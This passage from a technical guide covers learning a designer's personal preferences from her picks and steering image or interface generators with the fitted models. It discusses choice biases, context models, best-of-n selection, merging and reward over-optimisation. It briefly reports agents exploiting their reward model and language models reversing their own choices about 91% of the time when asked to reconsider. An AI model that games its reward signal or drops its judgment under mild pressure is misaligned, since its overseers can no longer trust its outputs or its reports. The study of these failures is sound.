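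Three assumptions let the builder look for misleading poster picks by changing one condition at a time. The first is that the designer picks the better poster more often than the worse one. The second is that some causes of error, such as a poster's position on the screen, have nothing to do with what she values, so the builder can vary them separately. The third is that she judges better in some conditions than in others, for instance when she has time. Her picks can't prove any of these assumptions, but few people would dispute them.

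### Whether a preference is anything more than a choice

The strictest form of revealed preference theory holds that preferences are just patterns in what people choose, so no choice could misrepresent them. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people sometimes act out of duty and choose what is worse for them. He also pointed out that choices depend on the available options. A polite guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but not when it holds only one, although his taste for apples hasn't changed.

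The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that choices depend on beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks her favourite option is unavailable will choose another. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the related example of a person who joins a riot against the government. He would clearly rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may have joined only because he thinks it is dangerous to stay out.

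In response to such arguments, Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists have to refer to a person's beliefs to describe the options, but argues that they can still treat the preference between those options as a pattern of behaviour. On this view, the guest faced different options, because taking an apple is not the same as taking the last apple. Critics also object that a preference can't explain a choice if it is nothing more than a choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can unify many choices instead of identifying their cause.

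Suppose our designer picks a grey poster because her client forbids red. Thoma's approach would describe the option as a grey poster for this client. Hausman would say that she does prefer the grey one, since he takes preferences to include everything that matters to a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. Her choice is consistent with the theory on either account, but the model will still be wrong if it assumes she will avoid red for the next client. Someone has to tell the builder about the client's rule, which belongs in the brief.

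### Position and length

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In the softmax formula, odds of four to one correspond to a difference in utility of about 1.4. The pairs differed only in position, so the effect is probably smaller when the outputs themselves differ.

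If the program shuffles positions, the builder can check whether the person favours one position by counting how often each one wins. Over 100 pairs, chance alone would give the left position about 50 wins, with a standard error of five, so 60 or more would be a warning.

Length is harder to handle because a person may want more detail. To test this, the builder can pad a text without adding information and show it beside the original. If she picks the padded version, the builder should tell her that the two contain the same information and ask again. If she still prefers it, length is part of her standards. If she doesn't, the builder can have her compare texts of similar length, or fit a weight for length and leave it out when scoring new texts.

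Careless picks can also make a model favour longer answers. Wu trained reward models on choices between chatbot answers after reversing some of the choices at random. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original choices and 0.29 when 30% were reversed.

Good presentation can have a similar effect. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people judged a human annotator's and an AI system's notes on ableist language. They rated the two about equally when judging the notes one at a time, but 43.9% preferred the AI overall and 23.4% preferred the human. The paper attributes the difference to style and structure. A builder could test this explanation by putting both sets of notes in the same format.

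### The same drones as pictures and as numbers

With most posters and screens, nobody can say for certain that a pick was wrong. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) could judge picks with more certainty because they had simulated the flight performance of the AI-generated drones that participants chose among. The 29 students who flew drones as a hobby and 127 engineering students each worked on three problems, with two, eight and sixteen designs to choose from. For each problem, they saw the designs as interactive 3D pictures, as performance figures with a chart, and as both together.

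To define the best design, the researchers gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift (maximum lift minus the drone's own weight) and cost. They then ranked the designs by how close they were to the ideal and how far from the worst on all four. The table shows how often participants picked the top-ranked design.

| Designs to choose from | Guessing | Pictures only | Figures only | Both |
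|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

(These rates fit 160 responses, although the paper reports 156 participants.)

With pictures alone, participants did much worse than guessing, so they can't simply have lacked information. They favoured symmetrical drones with all the propellers level with the body, and the best designs didn't look like that. Adding pictures to the numbers also lowered accuracy. In the problem with two designs, 55 of the 155 people who had chosen the better drone from the numbers switched to the conventional one when they also saw pictures.

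A pooled Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two-drone problem would estimate the better drone's utility as 2.1 lower than the other's from the pictures, 3.4 higher from the figures and 0.6 higher from both.

It is less clear how many of these picks were mistakes. In the two-drone problem, the better design hovers twice as long, lifts almost twice as much and costs $657 instead of $845, so picking the other design was very likely a mistake. In the eight-drone problem, the most popular alternative hovers two seconds longer than the official best and costs $623 instead of $995, but lifts only about a quarter as much. Someone who cared more about cost could reasonably prefer it, as long as it could carry the load.

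Xu and colleagues also told participants that the designs might not work in real life and asked them to use their own judgement. They acknowledge that the pictures may have conveyed things their simulator missed, such as how a drone would behave in a crosswind. Participants seem to have seen the three displays in a fixed order, so practice may also explain some of the difference.

Eight or sixteen designs may have overwhelmed people, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but the larger problems also had different requirements and harder trade-offs. Accuracy with figures alone fell by half from two designs to eight, then only slightly from eight to sixteen, even though a random guess was half as likely to be right with sixteen. The researchers say they did not set out to vary the number of options.

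A builder can test both effects. To test the display, the builder can show some sets twice in the same form and others once as thumbnails and once at full size. If the designer changes her pick more often when the display changes, the display is affecting her choices. Showing outputs in the form in which people will eventually use them is usually safest. To test the number of options, the builder can take screens she picked from sets of eight and later pair each one with a screen she rejected from the same set. If the earlier picks win barely half of these pairs, she probably isn't comparing all eight carefully. Smaller sets would help, as would letting her make a shortlist first.

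### A worse option can help a similar one

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, imagine that 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. They then add a third option, the same London trip without the coffee. Although this option is simply worse than the first London trip, its presence raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the inferior option a decoy. Researchers have found such effects in many kinds of human choice, and even in jays and honeybees.

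Softmax can't produce this result, because adding an option can only reduce the shares of the others. If nobody picks the decoy, a softmax model fitted to the three-trip choices puts Paris 0.41 ahead of London in utility, compared with 0.85 when fitted to the original pair. Unlike a near-duplicate of equal quality, a decoy attracts picks to the option it resembles.

Generators often make decoys, such as a poster that is a clumsier version of another in the same set of eight. To test whether the decoy makes a designer choose the better version more often, the builder can show her the same two posters with and without the clumsy one. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the builder would need about 350 choices with the decoy and 350 without, far more than one designer will make in a session. It is more practical to remove any output that is clearly worse than a similar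 one before she sees the set.

Two other context effects often appear in the same research. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes. In the similarity effect, they choose an option less often when a similar one is added, such as a near-duplicate. Filtering out similar outputs reduces attraction and similarity effects but leaves compromise effects in place.

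### A choice model that includes the context

Context effects might seem to show that people have no stable preferences. De Peuter and colleagues build on a cognitive model, by Andrew Howes and colleagues, in which these effects arise even though preferences stay fixed. The model assumes that a person sees the options imprecisely and makes the best choice she can from two kinds of evidence:

1. A rough impression of each option's utility, equal to the true utility plus normally distributed noise.
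2. A comparison of every two options on each attribute, such as price. The result is "more", "less" or "about the same", and with a small probability it is random.

She combines the two using Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected utility. This explains the decoy's effect. If poster B beats poster D on every attribute, B can't be the worst of the three, but poster A still might be. A person who is unsure how good each poster is should therefore think a little better of B.

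Calculating the choice probabilities exactly requires averaging over every impression and comparison the person might have had, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks to approximate them. The first predicts the expected utilities from simulated impressions and comparisons. The second, called CRCS, predicts the choice probabilities directly from the options, the weights and the amount of noise. A builder can then search for the weights and noise that best explain the real choices.

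An older alternative, the linear context logit (LCL), keeps softmax but lets the weights change with the set. De Peuter and colleagues write its choice probabilities as

P(*i*) ∝ exp((*w* + *A* *x̄*)·*x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ lists the attributes of option *i*, *x̄* is their average over the set, and *A* is a table of numbers learned from data. With posters, *A* could make contrast matter more when all the posters shown are dense. LC-CRCS combines this adjustment with CRCS.

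The researchers compared the models on four collections of human choices. The table shows how much each model reduced the prediction error on held-out choices compared with Bradley–Terry, which here means softmax for sets of any size. The error for a choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it.

| Choices | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, three at a time | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
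| Voting districts, in pairs | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Cars, six at a time | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Rental properties, three at a time | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

These gains are modest, and the hotel and property studies used sets designed to provoke context effects. The gains would probably be smaller with ordinary sets of posters.

A second test is more relevant to what people value. In the voting-district study, participants judged which districts were more compact, and small groups separately ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the pairwise choices and compared the ranking it implied with the groups' rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for Bradley–Terry, 0.29 for LCL, 0.53 for LC-CRCS and 0.62 for CRCS. A better choice model can therefore recover utilities much more accurately even when it predicts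 choices only slightly better.

This result comes from only six sets, though, and the researchers used their knowledge of CRCS to restrict its noise settings during fitting. They report p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon test across the six sets, but with six pairs of values that test can't give a p-value below 0.016, so they presumably counted repeated fits as separate data.

The model could also help infer an individual's preferences. The property data include at least 530 choices from each participant. In simulated sessions using data from 75 of these people, a program chose up to 25 recorded questions per person and predicted the rest of that person's choices. Both versions of CRCS predicted significantly better than the other models after every question. In tests on car structures and drainage networks, the program made good recommendations after about ten questions, but CRCS simulated the designer's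 choices, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the program would work with real designers.

To use such a model, the builder must log every output in each set, including the rejected ones, and measure the same attributes in all of them. Each attribute needs a meaningful order, such as from less to more contrast. The individual numbers in an embedding usually lack one. CRCS works only for sets of one fixed size and needs many realistic sets for training. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that having too few explains its weaker result on cars. Most builders will find it easier to clean up the sets than to use such a model.

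### Picks the person would take back

A designer may click on a vivid poster because it catches her eye, then find it tiring the next morning. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a similar problem on media platforms, where users sometimes act on impulse and regret it. A platform that tries to please these users but sees only their clicks can end up keeping them for long sessions that they get little from. The argument is theoretical, but the problem also applies to any generator that learns from quick picks.

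The builder can check for impulsive picks by showing her some pairs again the next day. She will reverse some picks because people are inconsistent, but the direction of the reversals helps to separate inconsistency from impulse. If her choices follow the same probabilities on both days, she should switch from vivid to muted as often as from muted to vivid, however strongly she prefers one. Suppose she switches on 12 of 40 pairs, 10 of them from vivid to muted. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The builder should then fit the model to her second answers, or ask for picks only when she has time to look properly.

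When a person's second answers about a set of posters differ from her first, the second answers don't necessarily show her true standards. She may have seen so many vivid posters that she is bored with them. Asking her which answer she stands by, and why, helps to distinguish second thoughts from boredom.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Sometimes a person has no preference until asked for one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct preferences while answering rather than recalling existing ones, much as their criteria drift when they grade outputs. How a question is asked can therefore affect the answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) raises the possibility that people can judge either how good a decision was or how well it turned out, and that training or the interface can influence which they judge. Likewise, a person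 may pick one poster when asked "Which would you use?" and another when asked "Which is better designed?"

Experiments on choice blindness provide evidence that people lose track of their own choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped in the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made.

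Wu repeated the experiment with AI outputs. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page labelled the rejected answer as their selection and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. This participant then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

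These participants may not have cared much about the answers. Their original choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly mentioned it, so some may have noticed and not said so. Forty percent of them showed some awareness of the manipulation. A designer choosing a screen for her own app would probably notice more often. The safest conclusion is that the reasons people give after a choice are weak evidence of what caused it, which matters for any method that learns from such explanations.

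Telling people what they chose can also change what they choose next. Wu cites earlier work in which people were led to believe they had chosen a different face, and this affected their later choices. If a system tells our designer that she likes minimal layouts, she may agree partly because she was told so. Replacing her with a language model wouldn't solve the problem. When Wu asked thirteen models to reconsider a choice they had just made, they typically changed it about 91% of the time.

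Unstable choices do the most harm when the two answers are nearly equal. Wu reversed 30% of the choices in a training set, either among these close calls or among pairs where one answer was clearly better. Reversing the close calls changed which answer a reward model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear ones. Held-out accuracy is a poor indicator of such damage. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of choices at random.

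The builder can look for unformed preferences by repeating choices between closely matched outputs after a few days. Reversals in both directions suggest that the designer has no firm view, and the model should treat those outputs as nearly equal. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) reviews models that assume people can't tell apart options with similar utilities. It also covers people with several conflicting utilities, such as a designer who wants both calm and impact. Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. This should make their choices more consistent, though the criteria may still drift.

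### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position wins too often | Position | Shuffle outputs and count wins by position | Fit a position weight |
| Longer or more polished outputs keep winning | Length or presentation | Pair an output with a padded or reformatted copy | Match length and format, unless she says they matter |
| Picks change with the display | Display | Compare repeats in the same display with repeats in a new one | Show outputs as people will use them |
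| An output wins mainly beside a worse version of itself | Decoy | Show the same pair with and without the worse version | Remove clearly inferior versions, or model the context |
| Picks from large sets lose to outputs she rejected | Too many options | Pair each pick later with a rejected output | Use smaller sets or a shortlist |
| Next-day reversals mostly go one way | Impulse, or boredom | Ask which answer she stands by | Fit the answers she endorses |
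| Reversals go both ways | No firm preference | Repeat close calls after a few days | Treat the outputs as nearly equal |
| A taste disappears with a new client | Duty or an outside rule | Ask what she had to rule out | Put the rule in the brief |
| She keeps picking outputs with a fault and then fixing it | Ease of repair | Ask which output she would use unchanged | Learn from the finished version |

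## Making the generator follow the learned preferences

A fitted model can rank screens, but it doesn't change what the generator makes until the builder connects the two. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the easiest to set up.

| Method | What it needs from the preference model | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of *n* | A score for each finished output | Switch off the scorer |
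| Changing the prompt or adding examples | Preferences in words, or a few accepted outputs | Restore the old prompt |
| Guiding the sampling process | A score for unfinished outputs, and the changes that would raise it | Set the guidance strength to zero |
| Merging specialised models | A weight for each quality | Restore the old weights and merge again |
| Fine-tuning | Many labelled pairs, or a score that stays accurate as the generator changes | Reload the original model |

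In best-of-*n* selection, the generator makes *n* outputs for the same request, the checker removes those that break a stated constraint, and the scorer picks the highest-scoring of the rest. This works even with a commercial generator whose parameters the builder can't see. But each request takes *n* times as much generation, and however good the scorer is, the set will seldom include a kind of output the generator rarely makes. If our designer would accept only one passing screen in a hundred, a set of eight passing screens will include an acceptable one only about 8% of the time.

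Changing the prompt can make a rare kind of output common. The builder can add rules inferred from the designer's picks, or include her finished screens as examples. She can delete a bad rule without affecting the others. Examples are riskier because the generator may copy properties she doesn't care about, such as the colour of a header.

### Eight candidates, one pick and three updates

GUIDE, the system that twelve interface designers used to extend existing apps, combines the two methods. Lee and colleagues first trained its scorer on screenshots from 40 apps to identify which of two screens better matches an app's style. The scorer averages the embeddings of the app's reference screens into a prototype and scores a new screen by its similarity to that prototype. In each round, the designer picks one of eight candidates and edits it; participants averaged 27.6 edits per screen, in about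 three minutes. The style guide behind the chosen candidate becomes the new base. A language model compares the screen before and after the edits and writes four new versions of the guide, because the reason for an edit is often ambiguous. The finished screen joins the references, and the program updates the scorer's prototype.

The scorer is inactive while she designs, so it doesn't affect which candidates she sees. Later, when the generator works without her, the system makes eight screens for each request and keeps the one with the highest score.

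Lee and colleagues tried two ways of updating the prototype. One adds the finished screen to the average. The other subtracts the average embedding of the rejected candidates from the embedding of the chosen one, removes any part of the difference that lies along the existing prototype, and moves the prototype in the remaining direction. The second method produced the accuracies reported earlier, 64.7% on each round's new screens and 59.6% on a fixed set. Averaging in finished screens brought modest gains in the round-by-round test, but on the fixed set it made the scorer worse than using the original references alone. The rejected screens therefore seem to contain useful information that an average of accepted ones misses. The fixed set also appears to include rounds whose picks had already updated the scorer, so even 59.6% may be too high.

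For the blind comparison, each participant designed four screens for each of two apps, then judged ten pairs per app. One screen in each pair came from the generator before any feedback, and the other from the adapted version. The original generator was a strong baseline because it already had the app's reference screens and a generated style guide. The adapted generator won 61.5% of the decisive comparisons. Eight of the twelve participants favoured it overall, three were evenly split and one favoured the original. Its win rate by app ranged from 53.3% for a payments app to 66.7% for a food delivery app.

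This is good evidence that the whole loop improves how well screens fit a style, at least after a short session. Lee and colleagues didn't test the components separately, so the improvement could have come from the style guide, the references or the scorer. The scorer was only modestly accurate, which is a reason not to credit it with most of the improvement.

Some participants picked screens that were easy to fix, such as one with the wrong background. These picks also expose a weakness in the loop. The participants' corrections reach the references and the style guide, but if the scorer's update uses the candidate as picked, the prototype moves towards the wrong background. Comparing the finished screen with the rejected candidates would avoid this. Six participants also disliked having to pick a single candidate, often because different candidates had different strengths. In such cases,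 a pick counts in favour of the whole screen, including parts the designer would rather have taken from another.

### Guiding a design while it forms

Diffusion models make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A developer can steer each step towards outputs that a preference model would score higher, without retraining the generator. Kim, Park and Kim (2025) did this in *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* with a generator that lays out material in structural parts so that they can carry a given load.

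The generator sometimes drew parts that didn't reach their supports, or left pieces of material unattached. It already used software to discourage some of these faults, but many still appeared. People could spot them at a glance, and typically labelled more than 20 designs in a session of under two minutes. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier for each fault, often on fewer than 100 yes-or-no labels. They created more training examples from these labels by flipping the designs and altering them slightly. They also added noise to the designs, because the classifiers would have to judge parts that were still forming.

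At each step, the generator proposes an average next design, *μ*, and adds random variation with variance *v*. Guidance changes the average to

*μ*′ = *μ* + *λ* *v* ∇ log *R*(*x*)

where *x* is the unfinished design and *R*(*x*) is the classifier's probability that it is sound. The gradient, ∇ log *R*(*x*), indicates which small changes to the picture would raise that probability fastest. The number *λ* sets the strength of the guidance. The classifier for unattached material was unreliable on very noisy designs, so the researchers used it only in the later steps.

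The researchers tested 100 combinations of loads and supports, with three designs for each. A human evaluator found boundary faults, such as parts that missed their supports, in 48.3% of the original generator's designs and 31.3% of the guided ones. The researchers then collected labels on guided designs, trained new classifiers and averaged their predictions with those of the old ones. This reduced the rate to 28.7%, but the drop from 31.3% is smaller than the reported variation in either figure. Unattached material became slightly more common after the first round of guidance, at 7.3%, then fell to 4.67% after the second.

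A few minutes of labelling can therefore change what a generator makes, but these labels mark two faults that anyone can name, so they are closer to explicit constraints than to implicit preferences. A classifier trained on 100 answers to "Would you use this poster?" would have to find a much less obvious pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no labels don't capture degrees of quality, and suggest comparisons instead.

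### From choices to merge coefficients

Merging suits people who want the same qualities in different proportions. The builder fine-tunes one copy of a model for each quality, such as brevity or vivid imagery. These copies, called experts, start from the same base model, so a weighted average of their parameters gives a single new model. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) introduced Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which infers the weights from a person's choices. Unlike a factorised reward model, it doesn't need other people's choices, because the builder names the qualities in advance.

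For each pair, BPM scores both outputs on every quality, puts the scores on a common scale and subtracts one set from the other. It then divides the differences by the largest of them, ignoring signs, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. With *d* as the resulting list, the probability of picking A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·*d*/*τ*))

The person's weights, *w*, can't be negative and must add up to 1. The parameter *τ* measures how noisy the choices are. Before any choices, every quality has the same expected weight. Bayes' rule turns the choices into a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible set of weights. The average weights under the posterior become the merge coefficients.

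Suppose there are only two qualities, brevity and imagery. Text A is two standard deviations better than text B on brevity and one worse on imagery, so *d* is (1, −0.5). We think the reader's weights are equally likely to be (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), and we set *τ* to 0.5. A reader who mostly values brevity would pick A 80% of the time, and one who mostly values imagery would pick it 40% of the time. If the reader picks A, the probability that they mostly value brevity rises to two thirds, and the average weight on brevity rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The merged model is then 60% brevity expert and 40% imagery expert.

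Shen and colleagues tested BPM with libraries of 16 to 29 experts. Language models playing people with particular tastes, such as a children's librarian, made the choices and judged the results. The table shows how often they preferred BPM's output to another method's after 100 choices, excluding ties.

| BPM compared with | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging all experts equally | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
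| Equal merge, best of eight | 82.5% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Equal merge, with inferred rules in the prompt | 74.4% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| Merging with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Fine-tuning the base model on the same choices | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

BPM beat best-of-eight selection on all three tasks but lost to fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make chosen outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. With 500 choices, BPM overtook fine-tuning on summaries and roughly matched it on stories, but remained far behind on captions. Merging is still attractive for a service with many users, because they can all share one library and no model has to be trained for each person. For a single long-term user, fine-tuning may be worthwhile. The builder should keep the original model, because if fine-tuning teaches one wrong preference among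 several right ones, there is no separate rule to delete.

The maximum-likelihood version uses the same choice formula without the prior, and the judges preferred its outputs too. BPM's main advantage over this version is that its coefficients varied less between samples of 100 choices or fewer.

BPM also gives an interval for each weight divided by *τ*. In simulations where the true values came from BPM's own prior, its 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. But intervals based on the prior alone also contained it about 90% of the time and were slightly narrower. The good coverage is therefore almost no evidence of what BPM had learned from the choices. When Shen and colleagues fitted the model with a prior that pulled the weights twice as strongly towards equality, the intervals for the weights themselves contained the true value only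 71–77% of the time.

The only human evidence comes from one of the researchers, who chose and judged captions while playing a picture-book reader and then a magazine editor. In each role, the researcher preferred the model fitted to that role in about 95% of decided comparisons. The merged models clearly differed in the intended direction. But someone acting out a written description is expressing stated preferences, so BPM still needs a test with people who follow only their own tastes.

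### Why the highest score disappoints

The scorer learned from outputs that the generator made before any steering. Even without steering, its accuracy may drop when the designer makes new kinds of request. Steering adds another distribution shift because it favours outputs with unusually high scores, and some of those scores are high only because the scorer is wrong.

This happens even if the scorer is right on average. Suppose each screen's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 screens has a predicted gain of about 2.5. But half of the variance in the scores is error, so the gain in true value is only about 1.25.

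*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the fraction of the predicted gain that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the variances of the true value and the error. A builder who knows this fraction can correct the forecast, but the correction won't change which screen has the highest score.

The scorer in this example is better than most personal models. It would rank 75% of random pairs correctly if the designer's choices had no noise. Under the same assumptions, a scorer that ranks 60% correctly would gain only about 0.55 from picking the best of 16.

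Making more candidates always helps a little with errors of this kind, but it can do harm with others. Suppose one screen in 1,000 has a serious flaw that the scorer scores as excellent. The chance that a set contains such a screen is less than 1% for a set of eight but 63% for a set of 1,000, and when the set contains one, the scorer will pick it.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a large reward model play the part of the human, so that they always knew the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. For the best of *n*, it followed the formula

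*R* = *D*(*α* − *βD*), where *D* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the generator would normally make. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and its training data. The true score peaks when *D* is *α*/(2*β*), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

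They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. This threshold comes from fine-tuning language models for a wide range of requests, so it may not apply to a small model of one designer's taste in screens. But it is a reason not to search hard for outputs that score well on a network fine-tuned on a few dozen picks.

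BPM's tests include a similar failure. Shen and colleagues also tried optimising the inferred score more directly, by choosing whichever model from a set of experts and merges had outputs with the highest weighted score. On radiology summaries after 100 choices, the simulated readers liked this model's summaries much less than BPM's, and its win rate against the equal merge was 53.5 percentage points lower.

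### How far to search

The amount of safe optimisation depends on how many choices the scorer learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on divergence. When *K* is the smaller of the two, the builder could gain by searching further. Once it exceeds ln *M*, a higher limit adds no attainable gain and risks over-optimisation.

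In their more detailed version, the best limit is about ln(*pM*), where *p* is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to the current request. If our designer has made 30 choices and all of them are relevant to the new screen, the limit is 3.4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 80 outputs. If only a tenth are relevant, the limit is 1.1, or the best of about seven. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the builder cannot easily measure *p* and the theory describes what happens as these quantities grow large. Still, they suggest that a history of choices about dashboards justifies only a small search when the request is for a login screen.

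The formula also shows that more data helps slowly. With *p* at 1, the theoretical maximum gain rises from 2.9 standard deviations of true value with 30 comparisons to 3.6 with 300. The proof assumes that the values of different outputs are independent, whereas a personal model relies on similar screens having similar values. In experiments, the simpler formula fitted well for proxy models of three sizes, but the preferences again came from a large reward model, and the largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. Nobody seems to have tested the formula on a few dozen choices from one person.

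Builders who fine-tune with reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for divergence from the original generator. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The builder still has to find out where to stop. One way is to generate 64 screens for each of several requests and have the designer compare the best of the first four, the best of the first 16 and the best of all 64, without knowing which is which. If she doesn't prefer the winners from the larger sets, the extra search is wasted or harmful.

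### Fresh choices, caution and variety

New choices among steered outputs are the most direct remedy because they correct the scorer on the kind of output it now scores. Christiano and colleagues needed them to stop agents from exploiting their reward model. In the structural designs, the second round of labels reversed the rise in unattached material, although the evaluation was small. The builder should ask the designer about some of the highest-scoring screens. If she rejects many of them, the scorer is probably rewarding something she doesn't value.

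When nobody will check the output, the builder can subtract a multiple of the scorer's uncertainty from each score. Suppose a familiar layout has an estimated utility of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a strange one has 1.3 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Subtracting half the standard deviation gives 0.9 for the familiar layout and 0.8 for the strange one, so the system uses the familiar one despite its lower estimate. The earlier search rule did the reverse and favoured an unfamiliar poster, which made sense because the designer was about to judge the poster and could reject a bad one at a glance.

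The uncertainty can be estimated from a Bayesian posterior or from the disagreement among a group of models, called an ensemble. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similar pessimistic adjustments reduced the damage from over-optimisation. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, such as the earlier confusion of light colours with sparse layouts.

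Steering also makes outputs more alike, which leaves the designer fewer chances to correct a wrong estimate. Hagg (2021), in *Discovering the preference hypervolume*, studied a search that avoids this by keeping the best design it finds in each of many categories, such as car mirrors of different lengths and curvatures. A user selects some designs, and the search restarts from them. But restarting alone let the mirrors drift, and one ended up looking more like a rejected design than the selected one. Hagg therefore reduced a design's quality score in proportion to

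*s* / (*s* + *r*)

where *s* is its distance from the nearest selected design and *r* its distance from the nearest rejected one. The search could still keep a design close to the rejected ones if it had nothing better for that category, so the user continued to see alternatives.

In a simulation, the program planned paths out of a ring with three exits, and the user preferred one of them. Without steering, 33% of the paths used that exit. Restarting from selected paths raised this to 65%, the penalty alone to 58%, and both together to 72%. The methods did less well when the program evolved robot controllers instead of drawing paths, because a tiny change to a controller could send the robot through a different exit. Restarting alone reached only 44%, and both methods together reached 60%. A preference for one exit is much clearer than a taste in posters, but the test shows that a search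 can follow selections while keeping its categories.

For a screen generator, the simplest version is to reserve some places in every choice set for the original generator. In a set of eight, two screens could be chosen at random from the original generator's screens that pass the stated constraints, and the other six could come from the steered generator. If the designer starts picking the original generator's screens more than a quarter of the time, she prefers them to the steered ones, and the builder should reduce the steering before collecting more choices.

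### Personalisation in a public image generator

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, introduced personalisation in June 2024. Users build a profile by repeatedly picking the better of two images, and at launch the company suggested about 200 rankings or likes for the profile to work well. Personalisation became the default in version 7, released in April 2025, but users can still turn it off for a single image, so the steering is easy to undo whatever method produces it.

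The image pairs were not made for the user's current prompt, so the profile is more likely to capture general visual taste than the standards for a particular job. Our designer might love moody photographs and still need a bright, plain poster for a school. To test whether the profile helps, she could generate posters from the same prompts with personalisation on and off, then choose between them after a colleague has hidden which is which.

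## Testing whether the model captures the person's own standards

If our designer generates posters with personalisation on and off and prefers the personalised ones, her profile has probably helped. But it may have helped by producing posters that almost anyone would like better, or by exploiting a habit she would disown. No single test rules out every such explanation, so the builder needs several. The table lists them in the order it usually makes sense to run them.

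| Test | What a pass would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict her choices on requests kept out of the fitting | The model has learned something that carries over to new requests | Whether any of it is personal |
| 2. Beat a generic model, a pooled model and another person's model | Some of what it learned is particular to her | Whether that is a taste or a habit |
| 3. Come close to the limit set by her own consistency | Little is left to predict about pairs like these | Whether she chooses by her standards |
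| 4. Win a blind trial on new outputs that she judges | Steering with the model gives her outputs she prefers | Why she prefers them |
| 5. React as she does when one feature changes | The model weighs that feature much as she does | Every feature nobody changed |
| 6. Infer rules that she endorses more often than decoys | She recognises the rules as her own | Whether the list is complete |
| 7. Pass again after several weeks | Her standards and the model still match | Whether they will match on a new kind of job |

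### Holding out whole requests

In *DesignPref*, each description produced four screens, which make six pairs. Suppose a designer preferred A to B and B to C in the training pairs. A model could then predict her choice between A and C by memorizing that she tends to prefer A, without learning why. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues put all six pairs from a description in either the training set or the test set. If the model will also face new kinds of request, the builder should hold out every example of one kind, such as login screens.

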